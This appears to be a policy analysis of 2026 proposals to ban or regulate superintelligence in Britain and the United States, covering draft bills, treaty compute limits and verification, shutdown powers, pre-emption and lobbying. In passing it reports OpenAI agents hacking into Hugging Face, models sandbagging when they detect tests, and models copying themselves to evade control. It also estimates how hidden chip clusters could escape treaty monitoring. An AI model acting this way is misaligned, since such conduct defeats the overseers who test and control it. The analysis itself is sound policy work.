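Deliberately or recklessly developing superintelligence would carry a sentence of up to life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Deliberate work on automated AI research would carry the same penalties, even if nobody involved wanted superintelligence. A developer could not defend itself by pointing to good intentions or to its own voluntary safety commitments. (The drafting needs work: the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection.)

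Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that risked contributing to superintelligence, and in an emergency could give orders to a company that had broken no law. An emergency order would last up to six months and could be renewed. The Home Secretary would have to state the evidence and consider milder measures, but the draft provides no special right of appeal, so a company would have to ask a court for judicial review. These safeguards look weak after what happened to Anthropic under American security law.

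The draft would also require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement that bans superintelligence and restricts its precursors. The minister would have to convene a ministerial meeting every six months and report annually on the negotiations. These duties matter because the criminal offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. They could cover work at Google DeepMind's London laboratories but not a training run that OpenAI carried out entirely in the United States. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the domestic ban as a first step towards an international one.

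### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders announced the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September, and he and Casar unveiled it later that month. It is broader than the British draft. It would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The table compares the two proposals.

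| | ControlAI's draft for Britain | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Test for superintelligence | Could defeat the state's authorities | Broadly matches or exceeds people, or could disempower humanity |
| What stops earlier | Automated AI research and deliberate work on four skills | All advanced AI development, until a new agency has rules |
| Who enforces it | The Home Secretary, who could delegate | A new cabinet-level department |
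| Heaviest penalty for a person | Life imprisonment | 20 years in prison |
| Heaviest penalty for a company | 10 percent of turnover or £18 million, plus daily fines | Forced dissolution |
| International aim | A duty to seek a worldwide ban | A policy of seeking agreements and using export controls |

The word "match" could lead a court to decide that some products on sale are illegal, because leading models in late 2026 already equal or beat skilled people at many kinds of intellectual work. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the test as whether a system "exceeds" human ability, which would cover fewer products.

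According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU uses the same threshold. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, so the bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a licensing system for less capable models.

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the bill's "corporate death penalty" means dissolving a company and cancelling its charter. Several employees of AI companies nevertheless support the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press in a personal capacity that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

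### Can a law judge a system before it exists?

Nobody can test a superintelligence until someone has built one, and by then a prosecution may be useless. Developers cannot calculate which training run would break a ban in the way physicists can calculate how much enriched uranium makes a bomb. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records an answer in the House of Lords that both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it are still debated.

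Supporters deal with this by regulating the work that leads to superintelligence. Under ControlAI's draft, a court would presume a substantial risk once a developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, goes further by treating any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

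Drink-driving law works similarly, since a driver over the alcohol limit commits an offence even without crashing. This approach makes some harmless conduct illegal. But blood alcohol is much easier to measure than an AI system's skill at manipulation, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test. A ban that relied only on the definition of superintelligence would probably be unworkable. A ban that also covered precursors could work, but most of the argument would then be about whether it covered the right ones.

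### Can precursors be told apart from useful AI?

A model that is good at finding flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker too. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that two British government pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. ControlAI's draft tries to separate defensive from offensive abilities by covering only the ability to gain unauthorised access independently. But its precautions must also deal with abilities that are likely to carry over to hacking, such as programming.

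The definition for money is wider still. It covers a system that can independently obtain enough money or credit to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". An agent that earned enough from a small online shop to rent a server would arguably qualify.

The draft's provision on automated research covers AI that shapes the aims or methods of AI research when no person has approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could comply by having someone approve every stage, though this could become a formality if the AI worked much faster than the approver. The draft also makes no exception for safety research, so a team that set out to have AI independently design better safety tests could face the same penalties as a team that had it design a more powerful successor. Amodei's proposed speed limit, by contrast, exempts safety work.

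ControlAI's draft does contain some safeguards against excess. The Home Secretary would have to publish evidence that the precautions went no further than the threat required, review it at least every six months and keep the burden proportionate to the risk. Supporters can also reply that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face because they could hack independently, so a law that discouraged that ability would be serving its purpose.

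That reply justifies precautions better than life sentences. The safeguards do not narrow the separate offence of deliberately improving a precursor skill. A company that trained a model to probe banks' defences autonomously could commit a serious crime even if it meant to protect the banks. Parliament could fix this by exempting approved defensive and safety work, but someone would have to approve that work, which would bring back much of the licensing ControlAI used to propose.

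### Could anyone verify a treaty?

A ban in one country would do little if the work moved to another, so both bills look towards an international agreement. MIRI's draft agreement, which has the clearest limits, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations and any later round of training on an existing model above 10^23. Countries would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

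These limits are very low. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took 38 times as much computing power to train as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing AI, but companies could not train new models at anything near the present scale.

Verification would begin with the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Finding those already sold would be harder. Large data centres are difficult to hide because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, as it did at Huawei's Horinger site. Small ones are another matter. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that. The time a hidden group of chips needs for a training run is therefore

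operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

which gives the following results.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Someone cheating with 16 chips would need years to break the main limit, so the draft's monitoring threshold is sensible. With 1,000 chips, it would take a month. The 1,000 chips and their cooling would draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly 0.5% of the Huawei site's power, and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors would need purchase records, informants and intelligence agencies to find them.

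Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing, because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are working on. The developer would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to see whether they produced the same snapshots. This would work only if owners could not tamper with the chips and governments accepted inspections of computers that might also hold military secrets.

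Better training methods are the hardest thing to police, because inspectors cannot count them as they count chips. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, then in 40 months a training run of 10^24 operations could match one that takes 3.2 × 10^25 today. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training as well as the training itself. Researchers can do some of that work with little equipment, and AI systems can increasingly do it for them.

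Yudkowsky accepts that enforcement might require force, and wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent. MIRI proposes to reduce this danger by having the United States and China lead the agreement together, but neither has accepted a binding limit on its own developers.

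A treaty to ban superintelligence could probably stop the largest training runs, which matter most at present, but it could not stop small hidden clusters or research as reliably. It might therefore slow development for a very long time rather than prevent superintelligence. That would still be very valuable to anyone who thinks safety research needs decades, as long as the treaty did not stop that research too.

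### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour won power in 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). When peers asked about AI legislation again in July, the government pointed to a bill on "regulation for growth", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

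The government had meanwhile changed how it talked about the subject. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". The renamed institute would not work on bias or free speech, but it still studied loss of control. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* listed the ways AI could undermine human control among the subjects the institute studied. Kyle also told Parliament in a letter about the institute that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them.

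Before his bill, Sobel and ControlAI proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, but the government rejected it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch would be effective only with international agreement, which is largely true of a model that also runs abroad. But the amendment would give the state a power it now lacks, and a shutdown could still stop the copies in British data centres.

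### "Not the right approach"

The Hugging Face intrusion in July, the month Burnham took office, put more pressure on this position. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In September, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's bill but was "exploring" narrower action on threats to national security.

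On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a treaty. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, Stan reports. Parliament's joint committee on human rights separately called for a new AI bill, according to Mondaq.

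The institute's position also looked less secure that month. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged in the Commons that AI posed risks to national security. He had already given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table.

Narayan's statement of 12 October was the government's fullest response before the end of November. He confirmed that officials had been negotiating with laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to unreleased models, and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also announced plans to respond to serious harm caused by AI agents and to make wider use of AI to find flaws in government software. The government would consider using the cyber bill to deal with loss of control, including how organisations report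 near misses. It would also explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about AI development, a problem any treaty would have to solve.

Narayan told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. But he did not propose an AI bill or a legal right to test models, so AISI still depended on the companies' consent. A company could therefore keep the government from learning about the model that worried officials most by withholding it.

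### What happened to the bill in November

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. MPs apparently did not debate it that day. In *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, Davies (2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on the subject. It would not be unusual for a Ten Minute Rule bill to miss its debate. These bills wait behind other private members' bills on a few Fridays each year, and if time runs out, a single MP's objection can stop one from progressing.

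Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who led the later debate, planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". Such debates do not change the law. In November, a Commons committee also called for a regulator with the power to halt models. That would give Britain a power similar to one the European Commission already holds, without having to define superintelligence in a criminal statute.

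### The institute's letter and Burnham's four guardrails

In late November a cyberattack forced some services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions. On 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. The next day AISI sent Burnham a four-page letter, which was published on the government's website on 30 November (AI Security Institute, 2026).

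AISI's officials were "highly uncertain" but wrote that they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They thought recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

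Some of the institute's evidence concerned hacking. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)), while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3 (2^(12/5)). These figures are good evidence that AI's hacking ability is growing quickly, but weaker evidence about loss of control, which also depends on how models behave and what access people give them.

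Speaking to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, Burnham cited the letter and called for an international agreement on four guardrails. He wants the G20 to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the guardrails, and the table compares them with British law.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants countries to agree | What British law requires of AI developers |
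|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in | No specific duty |
| Openness | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | No general duty to report a model's misbehaviour |
| Independent checks | Experts can check how developers manage risks | No duty to admit AISI |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get it | Ordinary law against crimes such as fraud and hacking |

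The government's tone had changed a lot since Kyle attacked doomsayers. Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and took charge of a new Cabinet committee on AI. The government also put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. But Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI. G20 agreements normally have no legal force either, so even a signed compact would be a promise among governments until countries wrote it into law.

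The legislation he did promise to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, mainly regulates the organisations that attackers target. It would bring data centres under the rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It did not yet cover government services such as the DWP, and ministers offered only an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

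### What moved the government

Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* mostly credit the attack and the letter. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought both were needed to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The timing supports this, since ministers had heard the campaigners' arguments for at least a year and turned down their main requests. But the two events probably had different effects.

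The attack explains the urgency and the new reviews of departments' defences much better than it explains Burnham's call for human control over AI systems. He told MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If people used AI to break into a ministry, that would be misuse rather than loss of control.

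Burnham's warning about self-improving AI closely followed the institute's letter. Government experts had an advantage over campaigners because they had tested unreleased models and Burnham could quote them as his own advisers. He had also heard from the heads of two leading laboratories before the date on the letter, so the letter may have confirmed a view he was already forming.

The campaigners' influence is harder to trace. They had helped keep Parliament discussing the subject, and public warnings such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made it harder to ignore. The September letter had also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement on superintelligence. He did choose the G20 as his forum, though a prime minister about to host it could easily have thought of that himself. He did not adopt the ban, the kill switch or a regulator with power to halt models.

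## The contest over a federal law in Congress

The FRONTIER Act was the main frontier-AI safety bill before Congress in autumn 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker, mainly because it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

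Both texts would override some state laws. This is called pre-emption, and it has caused more trouble in Congress than the safety rules themselves.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill began as part of a 269-page draft on AI that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill.

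The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it places stricter duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire an evaluator licensed by the department, who judges at least every six months whether the developer's precautions are good enough. These evaluations cover models that the company uses only internally.

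Loss of control is reportable under the bill even if nobody is hurt, which would close the gap that kept the Hugging Face intrusion outside SB 53. (The bill does not define the term, so a company could still argue about what counts.)

Two other provisions are weaker than they look. Precautions are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an evaluator who expected great medical advances could in principle accept a considerable chance of disaster. The department may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as training methods become more efficient.

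Nobody needs approval to release a model. But the commerce secretary could stop one that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", in these steps.

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional objections.
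3. The secretary may then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and is renewable.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for 10 years. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit responds to the worry that officials could use older powers without clear rules, as they did against Anthropic in June. But an official could get round the limit by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as access by foreigners.

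Another bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senate majority leader John Thune and senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, by requiring developers to give information to an Energy Department programme before deployment, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains.

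### How Anthropic's draft differs

The table compares the FRONTIER Act with press descriptions of Anthropic's draft, including CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The first row gives the scope of Anthropic's June framework because a company spokesperson said the draft reflected that framework.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for richer ones | In the framework, developers of models above 10^25 operations with $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending |
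| Who evaluates | For the largest developers, evaluators with a federal licence | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required |
| What it takes to stop a model | The secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk; a court reviews the order later | The department convinces a federal judge of an imminent risk first |
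| State law | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides rules on the same three subjects, and perhaps state orders to suspend a model |

Both texts use SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). Anthropic's text covers only harm caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, while the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

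The larger difference is who has to go to court. The FRONTIER Act keeps a model off while the developer argues its case, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves it on while the government argues, unless the judge acts quickly. A few days could matter a great deal if the model might copy itself to other computers.

Unlike Amodei's later proposals, neither text would let officials act against a danger that was likely but not yet imminent, such as a planned training run they expected to go badly.

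### Why advocates objected, and Anthropic's answer

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does. By Calvin's reading, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not have to defer to the department, and would have to consider how a halt might harm the developer.

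Charlie Bullock of LawAI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferring its rules on evaluators' access to information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it gave the department almost no power to write detailed rules, and because unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer laboratories the easiest and cheapest audit. He also saw a respectable reason to limit the government's power to halt models, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse it; something similar had just happened to Anthropic.

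The most awkward criticism came from Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) had written that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. The framework's options included letting the government halt a model provisionally and go to court afterwards, and licensing evaluators. The October draft contained a pre-emption clause but neither of these measures, so it did not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law.

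Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered on 18 October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces much of the statement. Cimino promised to rewrite the pre-emption clause so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. He said that the harm threshold probably needed another look, and that the company was working on ways to stop laboratories from shopping for lenient evaluators. He defended court approval as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody used the power.

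Cimino also pointed out two improvements since June. A court could halt a model that a company used only internally, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz welcomed the first but wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

The draft's effect on other agencies' powers is unclear. Cimino said it would not replace the government's national-security powers or export controls, but CNA reported that it explicitly barred every other agency from suspending a model. Both accounts can be accurate only if the bar is narrower than CNA's description suggests.

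David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the draft for the opposite reason. He said its lower threshold could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian-language report. Few start-ups would meet the revenue or spending test in the June framework. Amodei's November proposals went well beyond the company's own draft and would leave both states and regulators with more power.

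### Fifty state laws or one

The argument over pre-emption is about whether a federal law should stop states from setting stricter rules (a ceiling) or only set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor).

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the FRONTIER Act, warned of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The argument against a patchwork is stronger for AI than for many products because a developer cannot train one version of a model for California and another for Texas. The strictest state therefore effectively sets the rule for people who cannot vote there. Each new law also adds legal costs, which small companies are least able to afford.

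Opponents reply that states legislate because Congress does not. In the same article, Brad Carson of ARI called state lawmakers a "backstop" and said that restricting them would be a generational mistake. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company preferred a federal law but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

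On frontier safety, the patchwork of conflicting state laws is so far mostly hypothetical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts are converging on the same central requirement, a published safety framework. They usually differ only in degree, as with reporting deadlines, so a company can satisfy them all by following the strictest. They would conflict if one state required what another forbids, but supporters of pre-emption have not produced a good example from these laws. The case for pre-emption could become stronger if more states adopt shutdown powers or their own testing regimes, as California now proposes to.

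### Attempts to block state rules since 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Their proposal included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Amodei opposed it and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the proposal from that summer's budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

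In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court and told other agencies to consider withholding federal money, including broadband grants, from states with such laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states.

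DeSantis was right that the order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The government has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the constitution, and there is no federal statute on frontier safety for SB 53 to conflict with. The government could argue that a state law burdens commerce between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Threats to funding may work better than lawsuits, since a state can lose money even if its law is valid.

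Obernolte and Trahan's June draft offered states better terms, but still pleased few people. It would have overridden state laws on how developers build models for only three years and replaced them with federal safety rules. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue.

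The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its pre-emption clause has no expiry date. The clause would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office (cited in Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could still apply general laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy. Newsom's plan for independent testing would not survive, but his proposed state power to order a shutdown might, because it is not among the three subjects the bill lists. ARI objects to the clause in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

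Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, still calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far, because it leaves technical standards to evaluators who can update them. After the election Trahan began to rewrite it to set a minimum standard rather than a maximum, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarise in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

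### Do large companies want rules to shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI ask for safety laws because they can afford to comply and start-ups cannot.

The bills exempt nearly all small companies, whereas bills with that purpose should exempt few. A developer that stays below 10^26 operations has no obligations under the FRONTIER Act, and that much computing costs $100 million at the earlier example's price of $1 per 10^18 operations.

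The best evidence for the charge, though, is that compliance would burden companies just above the threshold most, as with the EU's rules. If a framework and an annual audit cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company that has just spent its first $1 billion over three years would pay about 6 percent of its yearly AI spending (20 ÷ 333). A company that has spent $10 billion over the same period would pay 0.6 percent for the same work, although it would also need a licensed evaluator.

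The companies' lobbying suggests otherwise. If established firms expected to profit from regulation, they would presumably support it together, yet OpenAI's president and one of its main investors have paid for a campaign against restrictive rules. Mowshowitz adds in a September post that laboratories discourage their employees from talking about existential risk, which would be strange if such talk were marketing. That is a fair point, but it offers little evidence of what a company's lobbyists ask for in private.

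The clauses themselves are better evidence.

| Clause | Who gains most | Does it shut out rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties only for rich developers | Smaller developers | No |
| Yearly audits for large developers | The public, and auditors | Slightly, because they cost mid-sized companies proportionately more |
| Override of state rules | Developers that would otherwise face stricter states | No |
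| Evaluators without a licence (Anthropic's draft) | Developers that want an easy audit | No |
| Court approval before a halt (Anthropic's draft) | Any developer whose model alarms officials | No |

The last three clauses would ease the burden on regulated companies, including Anthropic's competitors. This is a more ordinary kind of regulatory capture, in which an industry accepts a law and then weakens it. Critics who worry that the law would shield established companies from competition are mostly looking at the wrong clauses.

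### The money on both sides

Leading the Future, the largest political group against restrictive AI rules, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name its donors. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. OpenAI says they gave in a personal capacity, and The New York Times reported that they had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. The group says it wants a responsible national framework.

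Meta had put $65 million into politics but withdrew $25 million of it before the vote, according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes.

Public First Action, on the other side, supports AI safeguards and opposes federal pre-emption. Anthropic gave it $20 million on the condition that none of the money be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. By October Anthropic's total had reached at least $40 million, Reuters reported. Anthropic was therefore funding a group that opposed pre-emption in the same month that its own pre-emption clause leaked. Perhaps it thought the clause was needed to win Republican votes, but the group's other supporters could reasonably feel misled.

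Public First Action is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer found that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Anthropic's gift could not be used that way, so the money must have come from undisclosed donors. This is lawful and common, but it looks bad for a group whose first policy demand is transparency from AI companies. Leading the Future does name its donors, though it also funds a non-profit, Build American AI, that does not.

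### What voters say about AI rules

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, which Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on AI risk, says four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. The figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey in which about 3,000 adults chose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" even if development slowed and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question also covered data security, which is popular for reasons unrelated to loss of control over AI, and it didn't name anything specific that people would have to give up.

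The pollster David Shor found in September that 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet voters ranked AI 22nd in importance among 39 issues, about level with crime. After the November election, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

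These results conflict less than they seem to, because voters can call many issues a major factor when asked about each one separately, while a ranking makes them choose. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56 percent were probably thinking of their electricity bills. A politician could conclude that it is safe to vote for AI rules, but the results don't show that opposing them is politically risky.

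### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues at Tech Policy Press. The new Congress meets in January.

A Democratic House majority can pass a bill without Republican help. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. That is within reach because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy already want action. A September hearing on rogue AI also went well for safety advocates. The head of METR and other critics testified, and an observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought every senator there wanted new legislation quickly. One senator asked whether recursive self-improvement should be illegal.

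The president's veto is the real obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need

290 − 259 = 31 House Republicans and 67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators.

Wiblin thinks a strong bill could win the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans only after another shock at least as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. The FRONTIER Act started with three Republican backers in the House.

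Congress can also attach AI rules to a bill that it must pass, such as the annual defence bill, which is politically risky for a president to veto. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Leaders of both parties already support adding limits on chip exports to this year's version. Wiblin suggests using the same method to give CAISSI proper funding. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget. Opponents can use the method too, and Mowshowitz has warned that the outgoing Republican Congress could use its last weeks to pass pre-emption with little enforcement in return.

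Investigations need neither 60 votes nor the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and make executives testify under oath about incidents, unpublished safety tests and models still in training. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against it because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.
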